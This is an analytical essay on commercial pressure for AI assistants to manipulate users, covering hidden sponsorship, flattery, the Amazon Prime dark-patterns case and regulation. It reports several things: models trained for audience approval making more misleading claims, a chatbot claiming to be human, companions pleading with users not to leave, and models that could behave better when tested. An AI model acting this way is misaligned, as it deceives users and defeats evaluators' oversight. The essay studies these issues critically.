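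The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than this. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It leaves out that Llama became more popular and more accurate on the same task. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training methods.

The sales results are the most relevant to an assistant that recommends products, and they are fairly encouraging. After training, Llama won about 59 more contests per thousand and made misleading claims in about three more pitches per thousand, so most of its gain probably came from better writing. The increase in misleading claims was smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model, which found misleading claims in 1.8% to 2.5% of pitches. The election results and Qwen's social media posts give stronger evidence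 that training for popularity can reduce accuracy.

El and Zou also asked people to choose between 925 pairs of product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. But they never received a product. A real buyer who expected silicone and got hard plastic could return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts. When they replaced the audience's biographies with demographic details such as age and income, misleading sales claims rose again, by 18% on average, but false claims in the election task didn't increase overall.

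The experiment resembles how a company picks whichever version of its assistant wins a quick comparison, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. It doesn't include customers who later find out that a recommendation was bad. A provider that trained on what users thought of a recommendation a month after buying might get quite different results.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign

In February 2026 Anthropic did roughly what the Transparent hotel chain would have done: it ran four Super Bowl campaign commercials that Marketing Brew (2026) describes as a not-so-subtle dig at OpenAI. THE Journal's *Anthropic Criticizes OpenAI Ad Strategy in Super Bowl Campaign* (2026) explains that actors played chatbots that befriended users in stilted, effusive voices and then tried to sell them something. Each commercial ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

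Altman called the commercials "funny" but "clearly dishonest" (Fortune, 2026). He had a point, because they showed sales talk inside the conversation, whereas OpenAI had promised in January to keep ads separate from answers. He also argued that Anthropic sells an expensive product, and that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the United States use Claude. These arguments don't address whether ads make an assistant less trustworthy, but they explain why many users might tolerate ads.

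EMARKETER reports that daily users rose 11% for Claude after the Super Bowl and 2.7% for ChatGPT, which also ran a commercial. ChatGPT almost certainly gained more users, though, because it was so much larger. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimates that Claude's downloads that week were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's fell 2%, Gemini's 12% and Grok's 15%. This comparison overstates the effect of the commercials, because Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, the week before the game.

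Most people who use free assistants seem willing to put up with ads. In a Forrester poll of 409 users, 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried them. This fits the hotel example's prediction that customers who learn about the unwelcome part of a cheap offer will stay if they can easily ignore it.

The campaign may have done more to discourage hidden advertising than to get users to switch assistants. It pushed Altman to tell a large audience that users would reject ads inside conversations. If OpenAI introduced such ads now, journalists could quote him, and millions of people already know what the ads look like. The campaign also made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to abandon its own promise.

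This kind of attack works best against a design that viewers can picture in 30 seconds. Flattery would be harder to attack, because people enjoy it and tend to believe compliments from their own chatbot. Exaggeration can also do harm, because a viewer who came away thinking that ChatGPT already inserted sales pitches into its answers would be worse at noticing the change if it ever did.

### Audits, rankings and business buyers

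Users don't have to detect manipulation themselves if they trust somebody else to do it. Gabaix and Laibson expect guides such as *Consumer Reports* to expose hidden charges faster, but they warn that nonprofit testers may lack money and commercial ones may profit from bad advice. Their example is personal finance magazines, which tend to recommend actively managing investments so that readers keep needing the magazines. A website that ranked assistants and earned a commission on new subscriptions would have a similar conflict of interest.

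Testers also need something simple to publish. A printer's running costs can be summarized in one figure, the price of ink per page, but Gabaix and Laibson point out that no such figure exists for a bank account with dozens of possible fees. Assistants are more like bank accounts, because an overall honesty score would combine things that matter to different people, as DarkBench's average does. Separate results would be more useful, such as how often an assistant recommends the more expensive of two equally good products, how often it sides with a user who is clearly in the wrong, and how many steps it takes to cancel.

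Gabaix and Laibson suggest asking customers, when they buy, what they expect to pay later. A tester could apply this method to assistant subscriptions without access to the provider's systems, by asking new subscribers how much use their plan allows per week and comparing their answers with what they get. If most of them expected far more, the provider has probably hidden something that matters, even if everything it told them was true.

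Any ranking would have to be updated often, because a provider can change its model within weeks. A provider could also make its model behave better when it recognises a test, so testers would need ordinary consumer accounts and realistic questions. The ranking would also have to be widely read. The rough estimate from the QuitGPT boycott implied that a manipulative design could stay profitable even if a quarter of users learned of it each month. Very few product tests reach that many people, so a ranking would probably influence providers mainly through newspapers, app stores and large customers.

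Large customers can put more pressure on providers than individuals can. A company choosing an assistant for 10,000 employees can test several on its own work before it signs, and if it later switches, the provider loses all 10,000 users at once. That gives providers a good reason to keep their assistants from padding output or inventing results. But as long as the work gets done, the company has less reason to check whether the assistant flatters its staff.

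Some business customers want the assistant to manipulate people. A travel site that earns more from certain airlines may prefer a model that promotes them when told to, as most models did in the flight-booking tests. When Claude refuses to recommend payday lenders, Anthropic becomes less attractive to a site that sells payday loans. Competition for these customers rewards providers whose models obey the business, and the people who use the site don't choose the model. A provider known for resisting such instructions could still attract customers if enough other businesses worried about their own reputations.

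### Agents that shop and cancel

Software that acts for the user could make it almost effortless to leave a service, compare options and read the small print. It could check every subscription once a month and cancel any that had gone unused. It could also ask three assistants the same shopping question and report where they disagree. Companies would then earn much less from quiet renewals and awkward cancellation pages, because these depend on people's limited patience.

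The hotel example suggests that agents won't necessarily protect people who don't have them. Suppose an agent cuts the trouble of avoiding the extras from $10 to $1. The share of unaware guests needed to sustain hidden charges then falls from 50% to 5%. If 10% of guests have no agent, revenue from the extras still lets the hotel offer a room for $98. Guests with agents pay $99 in all, counting the $1 of trouble, so they have no reason to switch to the honest hotel at $100. Guests without agents pay $118. Hidden charges could therefore last longer as agents spread, while fewer and fewer people pay them. They would disappear only once nearly everyone had an agent.

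Sellers will also adapt. El and Zou note that training a sales model on simulated customers becomes realistic when software does the buying, because the simulated customer then makes the decision. A seller could test thousands of descriptions on a copy of a popular shopping agent and keep the wording that misleads it into buying. Unlike the audience in their experiment, the agent can look up whether the watch case is really silicone. Whether it does depends on how its developer built it and how much computing its owner is willing to pay for.

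The owner also has to trust whoever supplies the agent. If OpenAI or Google provides it and takes a commission on purchases, it has the same conflict of interest as any other shopping assistant. The conflict is worst when someone asks an assistant to cancel its own subscription or find a better rival. An open-weight model on the user's computer would avoid the commission, and a competitor's assistant would at least have the opposite bias. Providers could also block outside agents from their account pages and cite security, sometimes truthfully.

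### Which designs competition discourages

Competition between assistants is likely to affect some designs very differently from others.

| Design | What users notice | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ads on every screen | The ads themselves | Helps, because a rival can offer fewer or none |
| Sponsored recommendations inside answers | Usually nothing | None, unless a tester or journalist exposes them |
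| Obstructed cancellation | The obstacles, but only on the way out | Little, because people choose a service before they try to leave it |
| Reduced usage limits | Work that stops halfway | Helps heavy users, who compare plans |
| Flattery | A pleasant, apparently fair reply | Harms, if providers compete for return visits |
| Teasers at the end of replies | A reason to send another message | Harms on free plans with ads, until users complain |

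The best evidence that competition does harm is OpenAI's "Code Orange" of October 2025. The head of ChatGPT cited competition as a reason to win back users whom the safer model had disappointed, so competition pushed the company back towards a design that people liked too much.

More rivals would not have removed that pressure, because a stricter assistant would still have lost users to a more agreeable one. A different measure of success might have reduced it. Chai kept more users for a month by rewarding replies they accepted than by rewarding replies that kept them typing. But a month may be too short to reveal bad advice about a marriage or a business. If providers competed on what customers thought of such advice a year later, flattery would probably do worse, but no provider is known to measure that.

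## Laws against dark patterns and how they reach chatbots

Competition does little to remove obstructive cancellation pages, but regulators have done more. Their best-known case concerned Amazon Prime memberships. Much of the evidence, such as buttons, small print and the number of clicks, was easy to capture in screenshots, but a chatbot can steer people without any of these.

### The Amazon Prime case

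The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sued Amazon in June 2023. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the FTC alleged that Amazon used dark patterns to enrol people in Prime because members are its most lucrative customers. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that the sign-up pages buried the price, billing frequency and automatic renewal, and misleadingly labelled the buttons for declining. One button read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made declining Prime look like agreeing to pay for delivery.

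Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options.

The FTC sued Amazon under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. ROSCA requires anyone selling a self-renewing subscription online to disclose its terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge found that Amazon had violated at least one part of ROSCA, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025). He also ruled that two executives could be personally liable for any violations proved at trial, as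 Value Added Resource's *Amazon, FTC Agree To $2.5B Settlement In Prime "Dark Patterns" Lawsuit* reports.

Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of the trial. It agreed to a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), but did not admit wrongdoing. Amazon must let customers cancel easily, for free, and by the method they used to sign up. An independent monitor checks that it complies. Amazon said it had largely been following these terms for several years, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. It had simplified cancellation in 2023, while the FTC was investigating, so the investigation probably helped customers well before the settlement did.

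### Did the penalty exceed the gains?

The refunds covered about 35 million customers, with a limit of $51 each, according to Fortune (2025). The full $2.5 billion settlement works out to about $71 per customer, or a little under five months of Prime at $14.99 a month. If the average customer paid for an unwanted membership for longer than that, Amazon collected more from these customers than it later gave up, but that average isn't public. The cost of delivering members' parcels reduces any gain, while their extra shopping increases it. The settlement equaled about 19 days of Amazon's subscription revenue.

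A company considering such a design would also weigh the chance of getting caught. B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case* reports that Amazon's refunds covered sign-ups as far back as June 2019. Over those six years, the manipulative design in the earlier example, which added 50 cents per user per month, would bring in $36 per user. A $71 penalty would outweigh that only if the company thought it had at least an even chance of paying it. Yet Amazon's was only the third civil penalty that the FTC had obtained under ROSCA.

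Penalties also come late. Campaigners had drawn attention to Amazon's designs more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). A manager who plans six months ahead has little reason to worry about a fine that far off. Personal liability may be a stronger deterrent, because shareholders bear most of a corporate fine, but an executive can lose their own money and career.

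### How well do such designs work?

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested similar designs on large samples of American adults. After participants filled in a survey about privacy, the researchers told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then billed monthly. Participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody paid.

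One group could simply accept or decline. Another saw a recommended "accept" button next to "other options", and had to state that they did not wish to protect their data in order to decline. In the aggressive version, people who still declined also had to sit through screens of information with ten-second timers, then answer a confusing final question. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

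| Design | Accepted the plan | Left the survey | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | Not reported | 5.7% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance and annoyed almost nobody, much like the teaser that delayed people's goodbyes to a companion app. The price barely mattered in a second experiment with 3,777 people, where 19.8% accepted the plan at $8.99 a month and 17.3% accepted it at $38.99. When the researchers asked a question with a double negative, a third of people gave the answer that signed them up, and half of those didn't realise they had accepted.

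Less educated people were easier to manipulate. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school diploma, but only from 17.8% to 22% among graduates. A law that relies on people to protect themselves will therefore tend to protect graduates best.

### When the dark pattern is a sentence

Suppose an assistant recommends a running shoe for flat feet without disclosing that the manufacturer paid for the mention. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a customer who interprets it reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer does.

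The shoe recommendation seems to qualify. Users can reasonably assume that advice is unpaid, particularly if the provider has promised that advertising doesn't influence answers. Payment also matters to buyers, since some people in the book-shopping experiment gave up their book once they learned which titles the chatbot had promoted. Strahilevitz lists disguised ads among the dark patterns that usually involve fraud. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a provider couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had learned the behavior in training.

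Labelling the sponsorship makes the case harder, because the sponsorship is no longer hidden even if the model still talks down competing products. Strahilevitz's symmetry principle could help by requiring information against a purchase to be as prominent as information in its favour. A regulator could compare the number of caveats attached to sponsored and unsponsored products. Counting sales would be less reliable. Concealed persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about half, so Luguri and Strahilevitz's test of whether a practice more than doubles uptake would miss it.

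The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which the law defines as those causing substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses count if enough people suffer them, so overcharging 50 million users by a dollar each could qualify. Users who suspect nothing have no reason to ask for a neutral comparison, which weakens the defence that they could have avoided the injury by asking for one. A better defence is that sponsorship pays for a free service, though it is weaker if labelled ads could pay for the same service.

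Flattery and teasers mostly fall outside both tests. A chatbot that tells someone their cereal café has potential is giving an opinion, and a teaser about a haircut takes only a minute of the reader's time. The FTC would have a stronger case if praise led someone to stop taking medication.

Even if the FTC won, a hidden recommendation might cost the provider little. The penalty against Amazon depended on ROSCA, which covers subscriptions and similar recurring charges. Recommending a shoe to someone on a free plan involves neither. The FTC generally can't impose a fine for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but it can obtain an order to stop and seek fines if the company breaks it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has also had to use a slower procedure to obtain refunds. State attorneys general, however, can often seek penalties under their own states' laws.

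### American rules for companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test them for harm. The FTC can demand such information without accusing a company of anything. It doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. It took almost four years to publish a report on a similar inquiry into social media and video services, which began in December 2020.

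California acted sooner. Its law SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
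- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They don't have to wait for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. But legislators removed the part of the bill most relevant to dark patterns, which would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement. A companion chatbot that begs an adult not to leave may therefore comply with the law.

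The definition could include ChatGPT when people use it as a friend, although the law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. New York has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces, and Mills also lists a Connecticut law, SB 5. None of the three seems to have led to a court judgment yet. Older laws have had more visible effects, and Mills cites settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine against Replika in Italy, partly for inadequate age checks.

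Requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI may change little within the conversation, because a company could display a notice that its characters aren't real while the characters claim to be human. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Phillips describes asking a Character.AI character in November 2026 whether it was human. It replied, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?"

### European laws already in force

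The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the EU's main digital laws as "narrow by design". Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort their ability to choose freely. But it applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and distribute it to the public, as Instagram does. Article 25 probably doesn't cover private conversations with an assistant. It also excludes practices already covered by the EU's unfair-practices directive or data protection law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

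The AI Act looks more promising because it covers the AI system itself. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that manipulated someone into buying overpriced shoes would not meet this threshold, but one that manipulated them into taking a ruinous loan might, as might one that cut a suicidal teenager off from their family. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm threshold.

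The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is easier to apply to an assistant. It bans misleading and aggressive practices by any company that targets consumers in the EU, including companies based elsewhere, and a practice can break it without causing significant harm. Its blacklist includes paid search results that aren't clearly disclosed. If a court treated an assistant's answer to a shopping question as a search result, a hidden sponsored recommendation would be illegal in all circumstances. Otherwise, the recommendation could still count as a misleading omission.

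Enforcement has been the main weakness. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but authorities must complete a complex assessment to prove a violation.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. As of early December, neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position on the proposal. Its rules would apply a year after it enters into force. Goodwin expected in 2025 that the act could enter into force by late 2027, so the rules are unlikely to bind anyone before late 2028.

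The proposal keeps the substance of the old directive but is a regulation, so it would apply directly in all 27 EU countries. This would also allow central enforcement in some cases (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 10 extends the ban on manipulative interfaces to every company that deals with consumers online, and adds a blacklist of ten deceptive designs. The proposal would also let customers cancel subscriptions online in a few clicks, and would prevent free trials from becoming paid plans without their active consent (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

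Whether Article 10 would cover the wording of a chatbot's reply depends on how courts interpret "online interfaces". The upgrade button is clearly part of the interface, but the sentence above it may not be. The proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). This change could matter more for chatbots, because a regulator could then challenge a plea to stay in a conversation even if the user bought nothing.

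Article 17 covers addictive features and explicitly includes certain AI interactions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act. But Article 17 would mostly just require companies to let users turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but decided against it, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be opt-in.

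A provider could add an off switch for teasers at the end of replies, but a flattering tone learned in training may be much harder to remove. Many users also wouldn't look for the switch, especially if they enjoyed the praise.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. For Amazon, which had sales of $638 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about $38 billion, or fifteen times the Prime settlement. For OpenAI, with projected revenue of $35 billion in 2026, it would be $2.1 billion, or about eight months of ChatGPT's advertising revenue at its December rate. Fines that large could make manipulation unprofitable even if the chance of getting caught were fairly small.

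The industry group CCIA objects in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the proposal duplicates existing rules. Apple, Google and TikTok made a similar argument during the consultation, according to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025). They are right about some practices, such as hidden sponsorship, but a rule that bans a named practice is easier to enforce than a general clause. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger argue for a broad law because they think manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement.

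The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, goes further for minors. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the same duties would apply to companions and general chatbots open to minors. This would avoid the gap left by laws that cover only companion apps. The act would also stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

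Roeingh doubts that providers can predict when attachment will become dependency. If a companion remembers a lonely child and says it missed them, any harm may become obvious only after months. The same design could affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. The proposal also doesn't expressly address training, where models often learn to be agreeable.

### The right to take data elsewhere

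EU data protection law gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. Where technically feasible, they can have the company send the data directly to a competitor. This should make it easier to leave an assistant, which raises s in the earlier inequality, but it doesn't help users notice manipulation.

The right to data portability covers what a user typed, but generally not what the company inferred from it. For example, OpenAI might infer from a year of ChatGPT conversations that someone prefers blunt criticism. That inference may be the most useful data to move and the easiest for OpenAI to withhold. The new provider also has no duty to accept the data. A common format for assistants' memories would probably help users more than a right to download a huge file they can't easily use.

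### A duty of loyalty

Lawmakers who ban specific practices can't anticipate everything a chatbot might write. Some legal scholars want a more general duty. Jack Balkin of Yale has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty that would bar companies from using data and design in ways that conflict with people's best interests.

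A duty of loyalty could cover an assistant's flattery even when it contains no false statement. A financial adviser who praised every investment idea to keep clients coming back would be disloyal even if each compliment were sincere. The comparison has some appeal because people tell assistants about their illnesses and marriages, as they might tell a professional.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019, before Khan led the FTC and brought the case against Amazon. They argued, among other things, that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, which would conflict with loyalty to users wherever manipulation was profitable. This objection is weaker for public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

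Vagueness is a bigger problem, since recommending an annual plan might serve a regular user well but waste an occasional user's money. A strict duty could also prevent providers from showing any ads, which would hurt people who can't afford a subscription. Critics of Australia's proposed ban on chatbots that create "emotional intimacy" object instead that it is "Orwellian" censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

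Compliance costs would burden small providers most, since a company with ten employees can't audit its model as OpenAI can. The KIDS Act addresses this by exempting small companies from monitoring after release, though a small companion app can harm each user as much as a large one can.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these objections. It could forbid providers from letting undisclosed payments influence advice, from rewarding a model for return visits without checking whether users benefit, and from making it hard for users to leave. Labelled ads and some flattery would remain legal, but companies would know what they had to change.

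### How could a regulator prove manipulation?

The FTC's case against Amazon concerned what the company knew as well as its web pages. Storyboard18's *Amazon agrees to $2.5 billion FTC settlement over Prime ‘dark patterns’* (2025) quotes an FTC filing alleging that Amazon "was aware for years" that it was charging people without their consent. This matters because a company can face civil penalties under ROSCA only if it knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. Internal emails were just as revealing in *United States v. Google*.

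A chatbot's provider holds several records that outsiders can't see.

| Record | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| Sample of replies | How often the model recommends sponsors and criticises their rivals |
| Past system prompts | Whether and when the company told the model to favour a sponsor |
| A/B test results | Whether managers knew that a manipulative version kept more users |
| Reward signals and their weights | Whether training rewarded return visits, clicks or sales |
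| Sponsors' contracts | Who paid, for what, and from what date |

With these records, a regulator could ask the same model the same shopping questions with and without the sponsor's instructions. A difference in recommendations would be strong evidence that the instructions caused the bias. If the bias came from training, the regulator would need to compare saved versions of the model from before and after the payments began. Counting recommendations would be more reliable than asking another model to judge whether each reply was deceptive, because such judges often disagree.

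A regulator could also ask customers what they thought they were getting, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did after their double-negative question. If half the people who bought a shoe on a chatbot's recommendation did not know that its maker had paid for the mention, a small label disclosing the payment would be a poor defence.

Reply logs are the most sensitive of these records because they contain people's private conversations, and users may have good reasons to delete them. A regulator could often do without the logs by testing a saved model with its own questions. This works only if the provider has kept the old model and its instructions, and providers update both frequently. Requiring providers to keep every released version of both, along with A/B test results, for a few years would preserve much of the evidence without keeping anyone's chats.

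Companies could respond by measuring less or writing less down, as Google did in 2019 when it dropped a company-wide search target because it feared a leak. If the law required companies to test for flattery and sponsor bias before release and to keep the results, missing records would themselves be a violation.
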